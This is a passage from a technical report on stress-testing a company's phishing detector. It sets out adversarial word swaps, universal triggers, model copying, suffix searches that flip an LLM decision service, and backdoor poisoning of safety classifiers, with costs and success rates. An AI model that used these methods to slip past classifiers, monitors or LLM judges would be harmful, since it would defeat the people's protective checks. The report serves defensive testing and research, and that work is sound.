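In a test of a sentiment classifier, an altered review must at least keep its true label, and a strict test also requires it to keep its meaning. A fraudster needs neither, because any rewording of the email that still gets the recipient to click the link or send the money is good enough. The same goes for someone trying to get an insult past an abuse filter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questioned in 2018 whether small, unnoticeable edits match the threats that real systems face. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) aims for altered texts that contain the same highly abusive language but receive a "benign" verdict, which is closer to the attacker's goal.

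This standard is looser than preserving the meaning. A fraudster can change an overdue invoice to a missed delivery, and the email can still lead to the same fake login page. Readers checking whether the two versions mean the same thing would reject this attack. Clumsy wording doesn't rule out an attack either. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) counts evading a detector among the cases where robustness to rare and unnatural text clearly matters.

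In other ways the standard is stricter. If a swap changes the name of the bank or makes the instructions incomprehensible, the email fails even if a reader would still label it as phishing. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that awkward vocabulary may put the recipient on guard. Readers in their study suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews and 21% of the original ones. Those readers knew that some texts were altered and were looking for them, so people skimming their mail would probably notice less. A fraudster who sends thousands of emails doesn't need to convince everyone. If awkward wording puts off half the recipients but gets ten times as many emails past the filter, the fraudster still fools more people.

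Which of the published results matter to the company depends on the standard. If an attack must preserve the meaning, success rates of 80 or 90% are too high, and Morris and colleagues' 5 to 15% is a better guide, though many of those successes are wrong word endings. If it only has to preserve the label, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews still count, but many of BAE's don't. None of these studies measured whether a message still achieved its purpose. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence about phishing, but Hauser and colleagues' 96 to 99% is no reason to dismiss the attack.

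One of their findings concerns the classifier itself, so it matters under any standard. The words TextFooler removed from news articles appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. The replacements also tended to be more common in articles with a different label. A phishing detector is probably also vulnerable to words that are rare in its training data or typical of legitimate mail, and a fraudster could exploit this with sensible words as well as absurd ones.

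Sensible substitutes are now easier to find. The poor substitutions of 2020 came from word vectors and BERT, while a current language model can rewrite a whole email and keep its request and link. Morris and colleagues did not establish how careful paraphrases would affect BERT, and neither do the rewording tests of 2026, which were mostly on Jev and LLM judges.

Recent work on fixed-label detectors also covers text other than reviews. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses generated text to attack detectors of spam, toxic language, disinformation and sensitive information, without querying the target. Its automatic quality measures are similarity to the original, fluency and the number of added grammatical errors. An altered spam message could score well on all three and no longer contain the offer it was meant to advertise.

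### Random substitutions as a defence

Hauser and colleagues also tried to make BERT resist these attacks. During training, they added copies of the texts in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words with randomly chosen neighbours, starting with the most important words. This alone reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp reviews.

They then added a step at classification time. The software makes eight copies of the incoming text, randomly replaces 40% of the words other than stop words in each, and adds up the classifier's outputs for all eight. An attack often depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random replacements tend to remove some of them. TextFooler's success rate fell to about 4% on both sets of texts, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point.

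The success rates of BERT-Attack and PWWS also fell below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted both attacks to words with a similarity of at least 0.5. On news, that restriction cut BERT-Attack's success rate from 79% to 21% before any defence.

More importantly, the attacks were finished before the random step began. The search did not use the complete system's output, so it could not look for words that also survive random replacement. The researchers acknowledge this, and expect an attack on the complete system to remain difficult because the attacker would get less reliable feedback. That is plausible, but until someone tests it, the 4% applies only to attacks fixed in advance. The random step also makes the detector's verdict less repeatable, so a fraudster might benefit from resending the same email.

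*TaeBench* (2024) filtered attacked texts for quality and then trained toxic language detectors on them, which made the detectors more resistant to attacks they had not seen.

A confidence threshold may catch some attacks without retraining. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), classifiers tended to be less confident about attacked texts than about ordinary ones. But these attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which probably explains much of the difference. A fraudster could keep substituting words until the detector classified the email as legitimate with confidence above the threshold.

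### Running and scoring the test

The company should start with phishing emails that its detector flags at the threshold it will use in practice, and try only to change their label from "phishing" to "legitimate". Some published success rates are calculated differently. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani et al., 2024) reports that its attack succeeded on 51% of hotel reviews and 26% of social media posts. These are percentages of all the sampled texts, including those that the classifier had got wrong before the attack.

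The attack should run with a fixed query budget against the complete system, including any text cleaning and random replacement. TextFooler needed more than a thousand queries for a 215-word film review. A fraudster could run that many on a downloaded copy of the detector but could hardly send that many test emails, so the success rate is worth reporting at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

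The company also has to use the same rules for acceptable edits when it compares two attacks. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler had looked stronger than an older attack only because it accepted worse replacements. The older attack, which combines and selects versions of a text over many rounds, had the better search method. Under the strict rules, it succeeded on 12.0% of film reviews and TextFooler succeeded on 10.6%, but it used about 4,400 queries per review while TextFooler used 27.

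A program can check that the link, the account number and the bank's name are unchanged. People should check the rest, since replacing a word with its antonym barely changes a sentence encoder's similarity score, and the language models that reviewed *JevAdvBench* often gave conflicting answers about which edits were valid. The reviewers should see the attacked emails mixed with unaltered phishing and ordinary mail, without knowing which is which. It is better to ask them what the sender wants the recipient to do, and whether the recipient could do it, than whether two versions are similar. Including unaltered phishing makes it possible to measure how often reviewers reject an email that has no substituted words.

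Suppose the detector flags 85% of phishing without an attack, and the company attacks 200 of the flagged emails. The detector now delivers 120 of them, an ASR of 60%. The reviewers decide 78 of these would still work, which reduces the ASR to 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 to 46%. The total miss rate is 66% before the reviewers' check (1 − 0.85 × 0.40) and 48% after it (1 − 0.85 × 0.61).

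The company should report both figures. The first includes emails that could no longer harm anyone. The second assumes that the fraudster gives up whenever the search produces a broken email, but a real fraudster would reject that version and keep searching. Rerunning the search on the 42 rejected emails, with their remaining query budget, would show how many the fraudster could still get past the detector in working order.

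## Testing the detector with universal triggers and attacks found on a copy

TextFooler can need more than a thousand queries to alter one long text, and a fraudster has to start again for each new email. A universal trigger, a short text that gets almost any phishing email delivered, would be more efficient because using it takes no queries. The fraudster can also search for one on a copy of the detector or on a similar model, so the company never sees the failed attempts.

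### One text for many emails

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers that push a classifier towards a chosen label. For our detector, the search would look for the trigger t that minimises

average over many phishing emails x of −log P(legitimate | t followed by x)

Averaging the loss across emails makes the trigger universal. Suppose one word lowers this loss by 2.0 on one email but raises it by 0.5 on three others, while a second word lowers it by 0.4 on all four. The average changes are −0.125 and −0.4, so the search selects the second word.

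The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every email in a batch. It computes the gradient at each of the three positions, averages it over the batch, and uses the HotFlip formula to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss there. Then it runs the model with each of the 20 most promising tokens in that position, keeps the best one, and moves to the next position. It repeats this on new batches until the trigger stops changing. The attacker needs the model's weights only to find the trigger, not to use it.

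One target was a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search, because putting "terrible" in front of a review would change its meaning. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another three-word trigger reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. A single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%.

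They also attacked networks that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They took pairs in which the second sentence did follow and put "nobody" in front of it. One network labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The researchers also searched for trigger words using two networks together and tested them on a third. Each of the five best words reduced the third network's accuracy on these pairs from 90.88% to about 1% or less. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, since the third network had learned from the same dataset and shared its architecture with one of the others. Some of the edits may also change the correct answer. "Nobody a man is sleeping" is ungrammatical, but a reader might take it as a denial and also label the pair a contradiction.

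### Why one trigger works on so many texts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

In the inference dataset, "nobody" has a higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "contradiction" than any other word. Wallace and colleagues also tested high-PMI words as triggers, without any gradient search. Adding "no" reduced one network's accuracy to 2.26% on pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. The networks had learned to associate these words with one label and gave them more weight than the rest of the sentence.

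As a quick first test, the company can rank the words and phrases in its training emails by their PMI with "legitimate", add the top ones to phishing emails that the detector flags, and count how many of those emails the detector then delivers. The company's own confidentiality notice is a likely candidate, since a fraudster can copy it from any reply.

This test can miss triggers because some of the words the gradient search found had low PMI. In a question-answering task, triggers made of high-PMI words worked only slightly better than inserting the attacker's preferred answer alone.

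A strong trigger also may not exist in the direction the fraudster needs. When the second sentence contradicted the first, trigger words reduced accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks recognise that the second sentence follows from the first mainly by the words the two share, and a fixed trigger can't add shared words to every pair. A phishing detector might be similarly hard to fool with a fixed trigger if it recognised legitimate mail by something that differs from email to email, such as a reference to an earlier message.

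### Triggers that look more natural

A simple filter could catch "zoning tapping fiennes", because its words appear an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with about 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that would be harder to spot. Instead of choosing tokens one by one, they used a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and adjusted the numbers with the classifier's gradient. Their eight-word phrases reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55% and on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%. The older method reduced accuracy further, to 2.85% and 15.51%. Human raters judged 44% of the new attack texts natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for real text.

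Phrases found on an older type of network also reduced BERT's accuracy, by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Phrases found on a network trained on one set of film reviews reduced the accuracy of a network trained on another set by 18 to 34 points. A fraudster could therefore train a phishing detector on a public collection of emails and search for triggers that fool it and might also fool the company's detector.

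More natural wording can make a trigger seem more effective than it is. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose phrases with common grammatical patterns and low perplexity, but did not exclude sentiment words. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A classifier may be right to label a review negative once it contains this phrase. For the same reason, the company's reviewers should reject any trigger that changes what the email asks for, such as a warning not to click the link.

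### Searching on a copy

A fraudster who doesn't have the detector's weights can train a copy of it and use the copy to find attacks. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues sent texts to a BERT classifier, recorded the probabilities it returned, and fine-tuned a public BERT model to reproduce them. They then used the copy's gradients to find the most informative words in a text, put typos in those words, and sent the altered texts to the original classifier.

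The table shows the results when the attacker sent as many texts as the original was trained on. The attacker did not have the training texts and used other reviews or news articles. The prices are what Google charged for a similar service at the time.

| Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Queries | Price | Altered texts the original got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5% | 85.3% | 22,142 | $22.10 | 48.6% |
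| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 94.1% | 520,000 | $520 | 35.5% |
| News topics | 94.5% | 90.5% | 112,000 | $112 | 47.5% |
| Blog topics | 97.1% | 88.2% | 7,098 | $7.10 | 64.9% |

The last column may include texts that the original would have got wrong even without typos, especially for Trustpilot. Even so, the least faithful copy, for blog topics, produced the most successful attacks, so a copy can evidently be useful without being very accurate. These attacks altered each text separately, but an attacker could also use a copy's gradients to search for a universal trigger.

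Attacks found on a copy succeeded less often when the attacker guessed the wrong model size. On news topics, 47.5% of attacks succeeded when the copy and the target were both the smaller version of BERT, and 59.3% when both were the larger one. When the sizes differed, 37 to 43% succeeded.

Hiding the probabilities helps only a little. *ADS-C* (2026) explains that probabilities make copying more effective than labels alone because they show how the original ranks the other possible labels. A two-label detector has no such ranking, but its probability still shows how close a text is to the threshold. When the service in He and colleagues' experiments returned only labels, the copies lost at most 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the attack success rate on Trustpilot reviews fell from 48.6% to 40.2%. Adding random noise to the probabilities protected the service only when the noise was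 strong enough to ruin its accuracy. At the strongest setting, the original's accuracy on Trustpilot reviews fell to 63.2%, while the copy still reached 82.7%.

Sometimes the attacker can recover part of the detector exactly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, mentions attacks that recover a fine-tuned classification layer when the attacker knows the public encoder beneath it. If the company left the encoder as it was and trained only w and b, the attacker can compute h for any text, and each returned probability gives one equation:

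log(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b

If the encoder produces 768 numbers, the attacker has 769 unknowns to solve for, so 769 suitable texts are enough if the service returns exact probabilities. Rounded probabilities require more texts. Fine-tuning the encoder as well prevents this calculation, because the attacker can no longer compute h.

The fraudster can't buy access to the company's private detector, so copying it would take thousands of test emails. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem, because each query may look ordinary even when the series as a whole doesn't. The company has a better chance of noticing such a series than the provider of a busy public service does. But if the company buys its detector from a security firm, the fraudster may be able to subscribe too.

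### When the weights are public

If the company uses a published detector unchanged, the fraudster can run the gradient search directly on the downloaded weights. The fraudster doesn't need to build a copy or send any queries, so the company has no traffic to monitor. The fraudster still doesn't know the company's threshold or how it cleans the text, but can allow for the threshold by searching for a trigger that lowers the phishing score as far as possible.

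Fine-tuning the published detector on the company's own emails makes the public file an imperfect copy of the detector in use. Whether that is enough protection depends on how much fine-tuning changes the detector, so the company should find triggers on the public version and test them on the fine-tuned one.

Attacks can also transfer between models that weren't built as copies of each other. Lan and colleagues altered the characters, words or sentences of texts, guided by Jev's probabilities, then sent the altered texts to five other typed decision models. After checks that the correct answer hadn't changed, 36.6% of Jev's correct decisions flipped under at least one edit, as did 12.5 to 22.5% of the other models'. In *JevAdvBench*, which also used commands and false arguments, attacks found on Jev flipped 34.0 to 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open models.

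A fraudster who practises on a free model needs the attack to transfer in the opposite direction, from that model to the target. According to Liu and colleagues, *Hidden Risks of Jev* tried this by finding a suffix on a local substitute without querying Jev. They object that the suffix stated a new request from the user, which can change the correct answer.

### Finding triggers from probabilities alone

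Liu and colleagues' attack, FlipJev, uses only the probabilities that Jev returns. The attacker adds a suffix of at most 32 tokens to a document and can't change the question. Most of the questions are about a document's topic, for example whether a news text is about sports. The attack targets documents for which Jev correctly answers "yes" with a probability of at least 0.8, and succeeds if the answer becomes "no". The suffix must not contain words related to the topic, so the correct answer stays the same. The researchers left film reviews out of their totals because added text can change a review's sentiment.

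The fixed injections that flipped nothing in 10,240 tests on emails included plain commands, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims that someone had already checked the email, and forged answers from Jev. The researchers compared each injected email with its clean version and a harmless control. Five fixed injections also failed on nine other sets of documents, in all 1,320 combinations of document and injection.

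FlipJev's search keeps the 16 best suffixes it has found. In each round it makes 64 new ones with small edits, such as inserting, deleting or swapping words, mostly using a list of about 110 words. It sends each new suffix to Jev with the document and ranks the results by the probability of "no", with a small penalty for length. Because no language model writes the suffixes, the search can run as fast as Jev answers. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so when a suffix seems to work, the search sends it three more times and accepts it only if at least two of those answers are wrong. Then it removes any words the suffix works without.

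The search was limited to 2,000 queries per document, which took about two minutes for an email. It flipped 58 of 180 documents (32%) from the nine sets, and 50 of those also flipped in at least six of ten new queries. Half of the successes took more than 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the 2,000-query limit. In a small comparison on three emails, random edits that ignored Jev's answers never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07, while the full search flipped one email and reached 0.48 on the other two.

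The program searched for a universal suffix by testing up to 5,000 candidates and ranking them by their average effect on ten documents. One suffix per set flipped 114 of 264 new documents (43%, 95% confidence interval 37 to 49%). No document flipped when it was unaltered or had a neutral note. The flip rate ranged from 10% for news and scientific abstracts to 67% for patents.

On a set of encyclopedia entries, the universal suffix flipped 63% of new documents, while separate searches flipped only 5% of their targets. Each candidate required ten queries, so a universal search could use about 50,000 queries and a separate search only 2,000. Given this difference, the results don't necessarily mean that universal suffixes are easier to find.

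Most of the flips were narrow. With the universal suffixes, the average probability of "no" was between 0.36 and 0.55 on every set. A filter that accepted "no" only at a probability of 0.8 or more would probably have stopped most of these attacks. But the search was set to stop once the probability passed 0.5, and the researchers didn't test how much higher it could go.

### Patterns, not commands

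None of these universal suffixes contains an instruction to choose an answer, so a screen for injected commands would probably miss them. When the researchers shuffled the words, Jev's answer did not change for any document. Swapping or deleting particular words cut the success rate to 4% or less, compared with 46% in a repeat test. Jev seems to react to certain words in a certain order, much as the older networks reacted to "nobody".

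A warning in the question gave little protection. When the question told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, the suffixes flipped 155 of the 264 documents, compared with 122 without the warning. The warning reduced flips from 42 to 7 on four sets, but raised them from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five. The warning happened to contain some of the words that the suffixes relied on.

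Changing the type of question helped more, but only against suffixes the attacker had already found. On those five sets, none worked when Jev had to choose between "yes" and "no" instead of estimating whether a statement was true. New searches against the choice question flipped 22 of 60 documents on two of the sets.

### How many tasks one trigger exposes

A trigger can attack only one task in a fixed-label detector, but a typed decision model performs many, so Liu and colleagues tried each set's suffix on the other eight sets, which used different questions. The suffixes succeeded 18% of the time on average over the 72 combinations, and in 11 of them the suffix flipped the model's decision on at least half of the documents. The best suffix, which came from a search on full scientific papers, flipped 90 to 100% of the decisions in five other tasks. The researchers used 20 documents per task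 and made no further queries to improve the suffix.

That suffix flipped only 50% of new documents in its own set. Those papers are much longer than the documents in the five other tasks, so the 14 added tokens may have had less influence on them. But length can't be the whole explanation, because two sets of short texts were not among the five.

| System | Where the attacker can search | What else the trigger may work on |
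|---|---|---|
| Detector trained privately | A copy, or a similar detector | Detectors with similar training data |
| Published detector, used unchanged | The downloaded weights | The same task at every company that uses it |
| Shared typed decision model | The public service | Other customers, including those with other questions |

The first row may be too optimistic, because private detectors built on the same public encoder might share some triggers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which triggers found on a pretrained language model also worked on models that others had fine-tuned from it with prompts.

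All of FlipJev's results are for Jev 1.13. *SO-Arena* (2026) has since evaluated version 1.14 and another closed service, OpenAI Decisions, for accuracy, speed and consistency, but not for resistance to this attack. A company that uses either would need to run a new search for suffixes, because an old suffix might fail only because the model has changed.

### What a reusable attack costs

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) gives Jev's announced price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. Liu and colleagues spent $25 on the separate searches for 180 documents, or about $0.14 per document. The searches succeeded for 58 documents, so each success cost about $0.43.

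The nine universal searches cost $27, or $3 per suffix. They tested 33,227 candidates on ten documents each, which makes about 332,000 queries at $0.00008 each. At the announced price, that is about 1,900 tokens per query, which is plausible because every query contained a document and four questions. A fraudster needs to ask only one question, so their queries could be shorter. The average request in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* had 630 tokens, and 50,000 queries of that length would cost $1.32.

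The table assumes that a $3 suffix works on 43% of documents, as it did on average in the tests.

| Documents attacked | Separate searches, cost per success | One suffix, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 | $6.95 |
| 17 | $0.43 | $0.41 |
| 1,000 | $0.43 | $0.007 |
| 100,000 | $0.43 | $0.00007 |

The universal suffix is cheaper from the 17th document on. If the attacker used it on a different task, where it succeeds 18% of the time on average, each success among 1,000 documents would cost about $0.017. These figures leave out the work of developing the attack, but queries for the whole FlipJev project cost only about $136.

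Low prices also make a detector cheaper to copy. The 7,098 queries that cost the attacker in He et al. $7.10 would cost about $0.19 at Jev's price, assuming 630 tokens per query. If the detector is published, the attacker doesn't pay for queries, only for the computer that runs the search.

A reused trigger is also easy to block once someone notices the same odd string in thousands of emails. Finding a new suffix would then cost the fraudster about another $3 and take a little over half an hour at the 65,000 queries per hour that Liu and colleagues reached on emails.

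## Weaknesses that come from the training data

A company may weaken its phishing detector when it chooses the training data, before any fraudster searches the finished detector for triggers. Unlike an LLM judge, which needs only a written policy, the detector needs thousands of labelled emails. Any difference between the phishing and legitimate examples can influence its verdicts, whether the difference is accidental or someone planted it.

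### Features that give away the source

Suppose the company takes its legitimate emails from its own archive and its phishing emails from a public collection. Only the archived emails have the company's footer, so a detector can use the footer to separate the two groups without learning anything about fraud. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The usual test on a random sample of held-out emails won't reveal the shortcut, because the footer predicts the label in those emails too.

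Developers often test detectors on prompts from the same datasets they used for training. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) pooled six public datasets of ordinary and malicious prompts, trained classifiers on a random 80% and tested them on the rest. Before they removed duplicates, 97% of the prompts came from one dataset. Their classifiers beat four published injection detectors, but those detectors may not have been trained on the same sources, which would have given the new classifiers an advantage.

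*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such tests overestimate performance. The study used 18 datasets containing 105,000 texts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules), injected instructions and harmless texts. The main classifier used the same formula as our detector's classification layer, but took h from inside a general language model whose weights stayed fixed. Fomin trained the classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

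With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. The table shows accuracy for the six datasets that came with their own test texts. Its two columns use partly different texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | Same source in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
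| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary email) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most to our company. All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. Based on the ordinary test, we would expect the filter to hold 8 of every 1,000 such emails, but it held 174 of every 1,000 when its training data contained no Enron emails.

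Six of the datasets contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognises the dataset also knows the label. To look for shortcuts, Fomin split the language model's vectors into many separate features, each of which ideally represents one concept, and trained the classifier on those. For each feature j, the study then calculated

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

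A retention of 1 means that the classifier relies on the feature just as much whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which covered 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). With a cutoff of 0.3 the share is 14%, and with 0.7 it is 56%. Removing the 14 features hardly changed the results on left-out datasets, because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

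Existing products also did badly on indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or other material that a model processes. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them, Llama Guard 27.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B prompted as a judge only 7.1%. Having no task-specific training set didn't make this judge reliable, but its owner could change the result by rewriting the prompt. On a smaller set of texts, four versions of the prompt caught between 11% and 93% of indirect attacks, with false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 18.9%. Of two encoders fine-tuned to detect injections, ProtectAI's caught 8% of the indirect attacks, and Deepset's caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

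Stronger judges did much better on new attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested detectors and LLM judges on 770 harmless messages to Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 attacks that a language model had refined step by step. Prompt Guard caught 16% of the attacks, ProtectAI's detector 40%, and the judges 81 to 92%. The published figures imply that the judge that caught the most attacks flagged about the same share of harmless messages as Prompt Guard, roughly 4.8%. However, the researchers had written the judges' prompt with these kinds of attack in mind, and some of the attacks were disguised harmful requests, which the detectors may not have been trained to catch. Le and colleagues partly blame the detectors' poor results on public datasets, where the attacks are old and repetitive and a detector can do well by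 reacting to words such as "ignore" and "override".

### How a shortcut becomes an attack

A shortcut helps the fraudster if a phishing email can imitate the feature and still work. The company's footer, for example, is easy to copy. If the detector has learned that phishing contains certain stock phrases, the fraudster only has to leave them out. The fraudster doesn't need to know what the detector learned, because a search for universal triggers can find such features automatically, as it found "nobody".

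Fomin tested classifiers only on unfamiliar datasets, not against deliberate attacks. A detector that does well on those datasets may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who searches for its remaining shortcuts.

### Detectors that go out of date

The detector also meets unfamiliar emails because fraudsters change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless chatbot prompts by date, from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The data are old. The study also assumed that attackers weren't trying to get past this detector, so the miss rate might rise faster if they were.

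The researchers then retrained the detectors every week, using either human labels or the detectors' own verdicts on that week's prompts. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Starting point | Never retrained | Retrained on own verdicts | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of data, whole model trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of data, whole model trained | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
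| One month, smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, only the classification layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

The jailbreaks changed slowly, so a good detector labeled most of them correctly and could keep up by training on its own labels, without human help. Weaker detectors improved little or got worse when trained on their own labels, apparently because they were learning from their own mistakes.

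Retraining the best detector on its own verdicts also didn't prepare it for new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% of the successful jailbreaks from one automated method that wasn't in its data, and 14% from another. If the company's detector classifies a new kind of phishing as legitimate, retraining on that verdict reinforces the mistake.

### Labels written by a judge

Human labels are expensive, so a company that already has an LLM judge may train the replacement on the judge's verdicts. One published encoder was trained on the majority vote of seven judges. Voting removes mistakes that only one or two judges make, but not those that most of them share.

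The judge in the invented example flagged 800 of 1,000 phishing emails. A detector that copied its verdicts exactly would score 100% on a test set the judge had labelled, but would still miss 200 of the 1,000 phishing emails.

A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's weaknesses. One of the answer graders that Zhao and colleagues tested rarely accepted empty answers, although it had learned from the verdicts of a model that often did. Its training responses probably contained few empty answers, so the teacher's weakness seldom produced a wrong label. The detector is more likely to copy a mistake that the judge makes regularly on the training emails, such as passing most fake invoices. Random mistakes should do less harm because they have no pattern for the detector to learn.

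A fraudster could also cause wrong labels on purpose. Suppose a phishing email contains an instruction to label it legitimate, the LLM judge follows it, and the company saves the email as a legitimate example. A classifier trained on such emails won't follow the instruction, but it may learn to associate the instruction's wording with legitimate mail. After the swap, the fraudster could then use the same wording as a trigger to get phishing emails classified as legitimate.

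We have argued for this sequence rather than measured it, but experiments support parts of it. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced an attack that changes only the labels in an image classifier's training data. After 3% of the labels were changed, a visual pattern caused the classifier to assign 99.7% of the targeted images to the class the attacker wanted. That attacker used optimisation to choose which labels to change, which is much more control than our fraudster has over a judge. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes hidden triggers in a teacher model that survive distillation, in which a student model is trained on the teacher's output.

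### Planting a trigger in the training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to the training set to change the finished model. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally unless a text contains a chosen trigger. In the simplest version, the attacker adds phishing emails that contain an unusual phrase and are labelled "legitimate". The phrase distinguishes them from correctly labelled phishing, so fine-tuning teaches the detector to rely on it. The detector's accuracy on emails without the phrase hardly changes.

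In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested data poisoning on RoBERTa with 67,439 training examples from film reviews. They added 50 negative examples that contained a film title and were labelled "positive". The trained model then classified every negative test sentence containing that title as positive, and two other trigger phrases worked equally well. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

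A company that suspected a phrase could search its training data for it, so the researchers also built poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger. In principle, the attacker wants the set of poisoned examples P that minimises

L_adv(θ*), where θ* = the weights after training on the clean examples and P

L_adv is low when the trained model gives the attacker's label to texts with the trigger. Training a whole model to test each candidate example would take far too long, so Wallace and colleagues simulated one training step, calculated how changing each token in the poisoned example would affect L_adv, and replaced tokens until the example contained none of the trigger's. With fifty of these concealed examples in the training data, the model gave the attacker's label to texts with the film title in 49% of cases.

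Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that adding clean training data mostly doesn't weaken a poisoning attack. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in an AI agent, found that no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the poisoned examples made up 49% of the data.

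Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to our company's situation in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to flag dangerous biology questions. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make it miss nearly all harmful questions that contained the attacker's trigger, whether the training set had 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. On an internal Anthropic classifier, 32 examples got 67 of 100 harmful questions through and 128 got all 100 through, in one training run each. Some of the Qwen classifiers also became easier to fool with other attacks, which might alert a tester, but the internal classifier changed little.

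| Study | Model | Poisoned examples | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | RoBERTa, film reviews | 50 | 67,439 examples |
| Bowers and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, safety classifier | About 32 | About 8,000 to 33,000 examples |
| SilentCall | Qwen3-4B, agent | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples |
| Souly and colleagues | New models, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens |

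Only RoBERTa is an encoder, so the exact number for a modern phishing detector is uncertain. But the company shouldn't expect collecting more emails to make it safe. Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that may fail on their own but produce a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learns from the clean examples that the trigger changes the output.

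Our fraudster can't open the company's training files, but can send the company emails. If the training data labels every unreported email as legitimate, 50 unreported phishing emails with the same phrase might be enough to teach the classifier to accept emails containing it. Wallace and colleagues note that attackers have already used simple poisoning against Gmail's spam filter.

### Poisoned base models

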